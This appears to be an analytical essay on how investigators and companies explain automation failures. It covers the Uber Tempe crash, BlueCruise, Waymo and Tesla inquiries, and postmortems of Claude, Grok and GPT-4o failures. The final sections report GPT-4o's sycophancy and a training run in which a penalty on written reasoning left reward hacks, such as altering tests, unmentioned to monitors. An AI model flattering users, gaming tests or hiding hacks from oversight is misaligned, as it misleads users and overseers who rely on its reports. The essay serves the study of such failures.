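The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Research on people who supervise machines, in settings from air traffic control to simulated factories, has found that they get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. The operator had driven this loop 73 times with the software in control, and a person who sees a car complete nearly every lap without trouble can come to believe that watching it is pointless.

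That plausibly explains how she came to think she could watch television at work. The idea that her attention slipped during the shift fits less well, because she had placed the phone before the car left the garage and the show began about two minutes after she drove out. The NTSB described the 26.5-second look as deliberate. If she was complacent, the complacency must have developed over earlier weeks, but the published analysis of her glances covers only the night of the crash. Recordings of her earlier shifts could have shown whether she had started out watchful and gradually stopped paying attention.

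About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control 3 seconds later. One response to a different kind of alert proves little, but it suggests that alerting her when action suppression began would not have been enough, since only 1.2 seconds remained before impact.

### One operator and few checks

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, and the other sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The operator in Tempe had trained under the old arrangement and began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

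After the change, the remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. There was also no second operator who might have seen Herzberg or objected to the first operator watching television. The NTSB described the second operator as a safeguard and a reminder to the first of her duties.

When operators began working alone, Uber also lost a source of information about their conduct. Every car had cameras, and Uber told the NTSB that managers spot-checked the recordings, but it could not document how often. The checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone might have broken a rule. The colleague in the next seat had been the person best placed to make such a report, so managers now had much less reason to look at the footage. Investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed this operator's recordings. Uber had given her a bonus for her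 performance in the last three months of 2017.

Uber had reason to know that phones were a problem, because it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes a policy of dismissing operators for any handling of a phone while operating a test car. Posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe stated that phones were not allowed in the left seat. Uber checked for violations only occasionally, and regular checks would presumably have found more.

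Uber had no formal safety plan for its self-driving division. In place of a guiding document, staff had the company's corporate values, including "We make bold bets." A technical team worked on system safety, but no separate department was responsible for the safety of operations. The head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

The NTSB summed this up as an "inadequate safety culture", a vague phrase that Uber's sequence of decisions makes specific. Uber could defend withholding the brakes for a second and switching off Volvo's system because an operator was watching. But it then halved the number of people watching and seldom checked on those who remained. Each decision looks tolerable if the other safeguards are sound, so a safety manager needs to consider them together. Uber had nobody whose main job was to do that.

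Uber brought back the second operator when it resumed testing in December 2018. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera system that chimed when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent the video to a supervisor. It also set up an independent safety department. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might do more good in the long run than the technical ones.

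### The order of the causes

The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. It attributed those failings, including the lack of measures against complacency, to the company's safety culture. The final factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

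One objection is that this puts the most weight on the person with the least power to change the system. IEEE Spectrum described "a cascade of poor design decisions", none of which the operator had made. The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came close to the same view in his opening remarks at the meeting where the Board decided on the cause. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports him saying that the actions of both the software and the operator were "symptoms of a deeper problem", the ineffective safety culture. It is odd that he then voted to name the operator's actions as the probable cause.

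The NTSB expected software under development to fail, so it examined the safeguard against those failures, which on the night of the crash was the operator. She had between 2 and 4 seconds to prevent the crash by doing the job Uber employed her to do. The braking figures partly support this focus on the operator. Removing the one-second delay after the software registered the emergency would have made only a modest difference, but an operator who looked up 3 seconds earlier could have stopped the car.

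But the NTSB also wrote that people are "very poor at this task" of watching for a machine's failures. If that is right, Uber should have expected some of its 254 operators in Tempe to stop watching eventually, and an explanation of the crash should cover more than this operator's failure. Volvo's City Safety system also weakens the case for ranking her failure first among the causes. If Volvo's simulation is even roughly right, leaving the system on would have saved Herzberg or spared her the worst of the impact, whatever the operator was doing.

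Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, agreed with the report but added his own statement. He rejected the word "accident" because the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He strongly criticized the operator, who knew that phones were forbidden, and said Herzberg bore some responsibility too. But he also applied the term automation complacency to Uber's managers, who had removed the second operator because everything was going so well. This extension of the term is useful because the managers, like the operator, were supervising a system that usually worked and relaxed their checks on it.

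Landsberg also wrote that, in hindsight, Volvo's system was better able to detect a pedestrian in those circumstances. Thatcham's test supports that claim to some extent, but the simulation cannot, because it assumed that detection would work.

The order in which the Board listed the causes is defensible if it reflects who could most easily have prevented this crash in its final seconds. It is a poor guide to preventing the next crash, and the Board seems to have recognised this, since it addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations. The Board also did not follow a fixed rule about order, since three months later it listed Autopilot's steering ahead of the driver's distraction in the Mountain View case.

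### Prosecutions

Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. In March 2019 Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk, who had reviewed the case for another Arizona county, said she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

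Because she pleaded guilty, no jury considered how much of the responsibility lay with Uber's design and management. Polk decided only whether Uber had committed a crime, not whether it had tested its cars safely.

### What became of the recommendations

Arizona had required very little of Uber. A 2015 order by the governor let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission, provided that someone could direct the car if necessary. The order also set up an oversight committee, which met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum. A committee representative told investigators that the group thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without making testing much safer.

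In letters dated 11 December, the NTSB (2019) asked Arizona to require a safety plan from every company that wanted to test, and to have experts review the plan before issuing a permit. The Board asked the association of motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same; 21 of them had no rules on such testing. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the company.

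The recommendations to NHTSA concerned safety self-assessments, in which developers describe how they keep their testing safe. These were voluntary, and NHTSA did not evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and to judge whether the safeguards described in them were adequate. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee the day after the Board's meeting, Sumwalt (2019) argued that the lack of suitable federal and state policy left the public exposed to unsafe testing.

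NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter the following March. It wrote that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to make testing safer and more open. The first point has some merit, and the NTSB had acknowledged that a standard test of a car's perception would be hard to devise. But a regulator does not need such a test to check whether a company has a safety plan, keeps two people in the car or reviews its own recordings. NHTSA said it would reconsider the recommendations when there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable.

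Uber told the NTSB in May 2019 that its safety management system would take four or five years to complete. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

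## Driving software that relies more on learned networks

The NTSB could trace how Uber's software got from an object's label to a braking command because engineers had written most of the steps in between. Some developers now train a network to do those steps as well. An end-to-end driving network takes in sensor data, often just camera images, and outputs the path the car should follow. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving, adjusting its parameters until its paths come close to the drivers' paths, rather than writing a rule for unknown objects or a list of goals.

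Tesla shifted toward learned networks in Full Self-Driving, which steers, turns and stops on ordinary streets while the driver supervises. The release notes for version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, described a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets.

### What an investigator could still find out

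If the delivery van that stopped for a plastic bag had run on such a network, its log would contain the camera images and a planned path that ended in a stop. It might contain no object labels, because the software would no longer need them for planning, and there would be no rule about animals for an engineer to find and change.

The engineer could still paint the bag out of the recording and run the edited recording through the same network. If the van drove on in the replay, the bag caused the stop. But she wouldn't know whether the network had responded to the bag's movement, its resemblance to an animal, or a pale patch like those often in view when human drivers braked.

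The unexplained part of the software in the Tempe crash ran from the laser reflections to the label assigned to each object, and in an end-to-end system it would extend to the planned path. A company could still place written rules, such as a braking limit or a one-second delay, after the network, just as it can after a hand-written planner. But the NTSB would not have the labels, and the predictions based on them, that made up most of its timeline.

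End-to-end systems can still produce outputs that people can read. One is the planned path, which controls the car but doesn't show why it makes a manoeuvre. Engineers can also train the network to output the objects it detects, for a display or as an aid to training. Unlike Uber's labels, these detections may not affect the path, because one branch of the network may produce them while another plans the path. In that case, a pedestrian's appearance on the screen would not prove that she had affected the plan.

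### Do the written reasons matter?

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, also produce written explanations. They take in camera images, generate text about the scene, such as a statement that the car should stop for a pedestrian, and then output a path. If the path depended on the text, investigators would have better evidence than Uber's labels. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the path usually depends only weakly on the text.

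Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without different kinds of information. Removing data about the car's own movement and its route lowered the planning scores sharply, while removing the written reasoning made little difference. So a model can learn to plan well without the text, but one trained with the text might still use it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, raised this objection and instead tested four models that were already trained.

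The researchers let each model write its reasoning about a scene and then changed its meaning, for example from nudging left to nudging right. The same model then produced a new path from the edited text and the original images. They measured the average distance between the old and new paths. Because a model may react to any change in its text, they subtracted the shift caused by a rewording that kept the meaning. For comparison, they also measured the shift when they blanked out the cameras.

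Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 was the model most sensitive to the text's meaning. Rewriting a decision moved its path by 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres caused by blanking the cameras. That is not trivial, since blanking the cameras is a drastic step and 64 centimetres can decide whether a car clears a parked truck. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, generally reacted more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler than when they changed what it said.

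Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. In one set of scenes, AutoVLA's path ended on the side its text stated in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155, slightly below the half expected by chance. The check is less reliable for small moves than for turns, because a car that nudges left on a road bending right still ends up to the right, and some of Alpamayo's statements were about nudges. But bends in the road should roughly even out over many scenes, and Alpamayo's typical end points for "left" and "right" were only a centimetre apart.

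*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between the reasoning text and the path in Alpamayo-1.5. When the model was given contradictory reasons for the same scene, from emergency braking to hard acceleration, its path did not measurably change. The two studies may differ because they altered the text in different ways, but in both, the text affected the path much less than the camera images did.

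*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these systems, describes some designs that produce both the text and the path from the same processed images, without making the path depend explicitly on the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training that rewards a model partly for reasoning that fits its actions, as scored by a separate critic. This training could make the text more accurate, but a model could also learn to write good reasons for a path it would have produced anyway.

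A crash investigator would therefore have to check such text against other records, much as the Tempe investigators did with the operator's account of her phone use. One way to check it is to edit the images. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared such edits for 425 objects across three models. The new text stopped mentioning the erased object, but the new path did not always match the new text.

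Investigators who had the recording and the software could use the same technique after a crash. They could also edit the list of detected objects to find out whether it affects the path or only the display. None of these experiments on text made that kind of edit.

### Ford BlueCruise: San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) is the most detailed official account of a newer driving system, though that system still had many human-readable parts. The report covers two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night, eight days apart, and three people died.

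In Philadelphia, on 3 March, a driver who had been drinking was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Her car hit a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius. A module in the Ford had recorded the system's readings five times a second for the last two seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the combined camera and radar data |
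|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | A moving vehicle 233 feet ahead, to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead |
| 0.2 | A stationary vehicle 26 feet ahead |

The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. For the next second the system recorded nothing ahead, while the Ford's distance from the Elantra fell from about 165 feet to about 65 feet. When the system registered the Elantra, its confidence was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5.

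Two of Ford's written rules limited braking in response to that detection. Automatic emergency braking required a confidence of 5. Ford had also designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. "Stationary" meant that the sensors had never registered the vehicle as moving. Ford told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, as Uber had been when it added its one-second delay. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the rule.

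If the Ford had braked at about 1 g, as hard as the road allowed, from the moment it detected the Elantra, it would still have hit the car at about 61 mph. Letting the cruise control respond to stationary vehicles would not have lowered that speed further, because it also had to detect the Elantra first. The late detection mattered more than either rule, and the NTSB did not explain it.

One second before the crash, the Ford's forward camera saved an image that shows a car about 100 feet ahead and the apparent shape of a person beside it, but the camera system reported no threat. The NTSB thought the detection 0.4 seconds before the crash most likely came from radar alone. It did not examine whether sensors of this generation can recognise a stationary vehicle at night at highway speed, because no federal rule set a performance standard for them. The report does not describe how Ford or its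 supplier built the camera software, but such software usually learns from data to recognise vehicles in images. The saved images, at 120 by 160 pixels, would probably have been too coarse for a useful replay.

The investigators ran an experiment on the camera that watches the driver. An image from the Philadelphia car showed the driver holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the system had rated her attentive. The NTSB put a person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the windshield. A similar experiment on the forward camera could also have been useful.

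In the San Antonio crash on 24 February, driver monitoring failed because of a written rule. The system warned drivers after they had looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road could restart the count. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked mostly at the central screen and glanced at the road three times, for a total of about one second, and the system gave no warning.

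The module that should have recorded the forward sensors' readings in San Antonio recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost power suddenly, but its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. The airbag module's data show only that automatic braking was switched on but the car did not request it. These records do not show whether the sensors detected the stopped Honda.

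The Board named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, it added the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it added the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise. The Board did not mention the 65 mph rule in any of its 20 findings. Ford told CNN, in a report carried by the television station KTVZ, that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is a narrow defence, because a rule can work as intended and still leave a car heading for a stopped one.

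### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have no driver to supervise them, so investigators can't attribute a mistake to a driver. In October 2025 NHTSA began looking into Waymo vehicles that had passed stopped school buses, after a video from Atlanta showed one going around a bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo filed a recall that December for a software issue that could cause this, and said it had finished updating the affected vehicles by 17 November.

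NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo's software update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

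As with Tesla's Autopilot recall, incidents after the update don't prove that the update had no effect, since more cars on the road or closer attention from schools could also have increased reports. NHTSA is now investigating whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. "Software issue" could mean a missing rule, a learned component that failed to recognise a stop arm, or a fault in how rules and learned components worked together. The NTSB also opened an inquiry into Waymo vehicles passing school buses.

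### Full Self-Driving

NHTSA opened its inquiries into Full Self-Driving because of how the cars behaved on the road. In October 2024 it opened one into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, into 2.88 million cars, over traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua story from October 2025, lists 58 reports at that point, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car had entered an intersection on a red light.

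An end-to-end design could make it harder to find out why a car ran a red light. The software might have missed the light, matched it to the wrong lane, or registered a red light for the correct lane and planned to drive on anyway. A modular system would log these as different events, and the last could probably be traced to a written rule. An end-to-end network might leave only images and a path, so an investigator would have to edit the light's colour or position and rerun the software to tell these causes apart.

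The clearest finding about Full Self-Driving is that a driver overrode it in a fatal crash. NTSB investigators confirmed this in July 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The crash was apparently the one on 19 June 2026 in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car had reportedly been using a driver-assistance system, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), and NHTSA opened an investigation. Investigators can establish an override from pedal and steering records whatever software was running, so this case does not test how well anyone can explain the network.

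Tesla's Cybercab removes that possibility because it has no pedals or steering wheel. NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 1,000 of these cars on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service with a few of them in Austin. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry concerns how Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards, a separate question from why its software drives as it does.

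| Inquiry | Stage | Deepest cause named |
|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise, San Antonio (NTSB) | Final report, March 2026 | A distracted driver; a system that failed to detect and respond to the stopped car |
| BlueCruise, Philadelphia (NTSB) | Final report, March 2026 | An impaired and distracted driver; speeding that Ford's design allowed |
| Waymo and school buses (NHTSA) | New query opened November 2026 | A software issue of unspecified kind |
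| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility and traffic violations (NHTSA) | Opened October 2024 and October 2025; one later upgraded | None when the inquiries opened |
| Full Self-Driving override (NTSB) | Investigators' finding, July 2026 | A driver who overrode the system |

### Software or data

The Philadelphia report in this table, which traces a detection through a confidence score to the brakes, is a finished NTSB investigation. The published account of the Full Self-Driving violations mostly describes what the cars did, but it comes from the start of an NHTSA inquiry, and NHTSA can order a recall without knowing how a network produced a particular path. The difference in detail therefore doesn't establish that learned software has made official explanations shallower.

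The two BlueCruise crashes make a better comparison because the cars were the same model with the same version of the software, and the same agency investigated both. The difference in depth between the investigations came entirely from the data. The agency could determine what the forward sensors had registered in the last two seconds before the Philadelphia crash, but it could not do so for San Antonio because one module had failed to record.

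End-to-end software will probably also limit explanations of crashes, because it has fewer written steps to trace. Experiments on driving models show that the text some of them produce is a poor substitute. The official inquiries have not yet tested whether end-to-end software limits explanations. A fair test would be a finished investigation of a crash caused by an end-to-end system, in which the NTSB had the full recording and could rerun the software with parts of the scene removed.

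## Company reports on language-model failures, 2025 and 2026

The network inside a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude turns text into more text through steps that no engineer wrote. Engineers do decide how to train the network, what instructions to give it and how to run it, and a failure can start at any of these stages. The company first trains the network to predict ordinary text well. It then tunes the network on examples of good answers and usually adds reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, scoring systems called reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Next the company writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. To run the model, the company's computers calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), pick one, add it to the text and repeat.

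System prompts and serving code are designed logic, like Uber's braking rules, while the trained network is a learned component. How deeply a company explains a failure should therefore depend on which of the two it started in, and this was mostly true in the reports of four AI companies.

### Faults in the code that served Claude

In early August 2025, people began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic began investigating late that month and found three overlapping faults in the systems that served the models, according to its report *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

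From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers it was preparing for a version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

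This explains who got worse answers and when, but Anthropic didn't explain why a server set up for very long texts would do badly with short ones.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, a type of AI chip. A feature meant to speed up the software then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. Claude could put a Thai word in the middle of an answer to an English question, and it sometimes wrote code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic withdrew the change on 2 September. Here too it named the faulty part but did not describe how that part produced the wrong probabilities.

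Anthropic went much further with a fault in the code that chooses each token. Once the network has calculated the probabilities, this code keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and then draws one of them at random. To do that it has to sort the tokens, which is awkward because the model is too big for one chip and the probabilities are spread over many. The trouble developed over nine months:

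- In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished when the model was set always to choose it. They added a workaround.
- In August 2025 they traced this to rounding. The model calculated its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, carried out some steps with more precise 32-bit numbers. The steps could then disagree about which token was the most probable.
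- On 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) they deployed new code that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.
- The workaround had been hiding another bug. To save time, the code used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Any errors should have been confined to the least likely ones, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations the method returned completely wrong results.

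Rounding can cause a model to discard its most probable token. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.4012, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one step computes the highest probability as 0.4012, and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability, it discards the most probable token because the stored value is too low.

The bug in the approximate method was intermittent. It depended on which operations ran before and after the method, and on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. They eventually produced a short test program that triggered the bug on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors, which is strong evidence that the fault was in the compiled code and not in anything Claude had learned. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and suspected from users' complaints that it had also affected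 Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there anyway, and it replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

This account is as deep as the NTSB's account of Uber's braking rules because people wrote the code in both cases. An engineer can follow a token from the network to the step that lost it and know in advance that an exact sort will keep it. Anthropic could also run the faulty step repeatedly, which the NTSB did not do with Uber's software. However, Anthropic did not publish a trace of any single bad answer through its code, while the NTSB followed one event from start to finish.

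Anthropic's usual tests had missed all three faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores didn't reflect the decline users were reporting. Privacy rules limited when engineers could read conversations, particularly those users had not sent in as feedback. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so they looked random from outside. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

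### Grok's instructions

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The update unexpectedly added old instructions about how to interpret users' posts, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted hateful and extremist replies, including some in which it called itself "MechaHitler".

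xAI ran what it called "ablations and experiments" to find out which instructions were responsible. In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and check whether the behaviour changes. In a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the company blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply, and the last was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already introduced, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

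Ablation suits this problem well. It resembles rerunning Uber's crash recording with one rule changed, but engineers can repeat it thousands of times with almost no effort. xAI named the lines but didn't publish how often Grok wrote hateful replies with and without each one, so outsiders can't judge how much any of them mattered.

The company also said, in a statement quoted by Wccftech, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", which is a stronger conclusion than ablation can support. An engineer can work out the consequences of a rule in Uber's planner on paper, but not those of an instruction to a language model. Grok's three lines contained no request for extremism, and a newspaper columnist given the same instructions would not have responded with extremist posts. Grok's posts, in which it called itself MechaHitler, depended on what training had taught it to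 do with such instructions.

At most, the ablations show that this model would not have written the posts without those lines. To show that the model was irrelevant, xAI would have had to give the same instructions and threads to other models and get similar results. Grok's earlier posts might also have helped, since xAI called the instructions "deprecated" and so had presumably used them before. If Grok wrote nothing similar during that earlier use, something else must also have changed. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, wrote at the time of the incident that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which seems to describe the model as much as its instructions.

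xAI explained the July posts more fully than it had explained an episode two months earlier, when Grok brought false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans into unrelated conversations. It blamed the earlier episode on an employee who had bypassed code review, but did not disclose what the employee had changed. After the July posts, it removed the old code, reworked the system and began publishing the new system prompt.

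### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

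OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Willison (2025) found the post "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer one from 2 May, which reminded him of a good postmortem on a system outage.

That second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

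For example, suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model writes an honest answer and a flattering one. The main signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, converted to the same scale, give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.54. If it counts for 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody has asked for it and the main signal still gives the honest answer the higher score.

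OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It reported no experiment that isolated the cause. OpenAI tests its adjustments separately before combining them, so its engineers could in principle have trained several versions of the update, each with one change left out, and measured how much each version flattered people. The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but it removed every change at once, so it doesn't show which changes were responsible.

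Another proposed cause was ChatGPT's system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt during the episode and again after the rollback, and had found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on the Sunday night as a remedy, so the two versions would have differed whether or not the old one had done any harm. Running the updated model with each prompt would have separated the prompt's effect from that of the model update, but only OpenAI could do that properly.

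OpenAI gave a more convincing account of how the update got past its checks. The model did well in automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though they didn't name flattery as the problem. OpenAI launched it despite their concerns because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new reward signal had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so it could pass the trial by flattering users.

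OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, also already had a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune. Uber's braking delay took effect automatically, whereas the Model Spec can shape a model only through training and instructions, and other influences in training can outweigh it.

### Where the goblins came from

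A year later, OpenAI traced a less serious fault much further. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. Usage grew with later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward signal.

The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities people could choose for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt called for playful language, which accounted for part of the difference.

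OpenAI then took responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others that answered the same problem without mentioning them. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses that mentioned the creatures higher, doing so in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same problem was sensible because goblins might have appeared more often in tasks that earned high scores for other reasons.

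The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet people who had never chosen that personality were also getting replies that mentioned goblins. OpenAI tracked the words during training with and without the prompt and found that their use had increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had spread from replies with the prompt to replies without it. It also found many examples containing the words in the material used to tune GPT-5.5. Models had written some of that material, so a habit rewarded in one round of training could appear in the examples used for the next.

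This account is much better than the one of GPT-4o's flattery because it includes a specific reward signal, a measured preference in that signal and a plausible route by which the effect spread. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. It did not report the decisive test, which would be to train the same model with and without the reward and compare how often each version mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 can't serve as that test because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. The habit may have got into the training data, but there could be other explanations.

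OpenAI designed the reward to encourage a nerdy style, and nobody intended it to favour goblins. The company showed that the reward did favour mentions of them but did not explain why. It also did not explain why raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most of the model's mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with the help of other software, to check for misbehaviour. One kind is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the test so that the broken program passes.

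Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts extended to the model's written reasoning. Google analysed this existing run to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect appeared only in the laboratory, unlike the failures at the other three companies.

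During the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The drop in hacking-related words alone would have made the penalty look effective. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

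As a rough calculation, suppose the model began with 100 hacks, mentioning 89 and omitting 11. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 by the end, of which it mentioned 80 and omitted 46. Unmentioned hacks would then have quadrupled, while those mentioned at all would have fallen by only a tenth. Since the model was taking more shortcuts, most of the drop in hacking words would have come from it writing less about them.

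This is unsurprising given how reinforcement learning works. Suppose a task is worth 1 point, the model can't do it honestly, and the penalty takes off half a point when the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest failure scores 0, a shortcut that the model mentions scores 0.5, and one that it doesn't mention scores 1. Training reinforces whatever scores highest, which here is taking the shortcut without mentioning it. This can happen without any engineer intending it or the model planning to deceive anyone.

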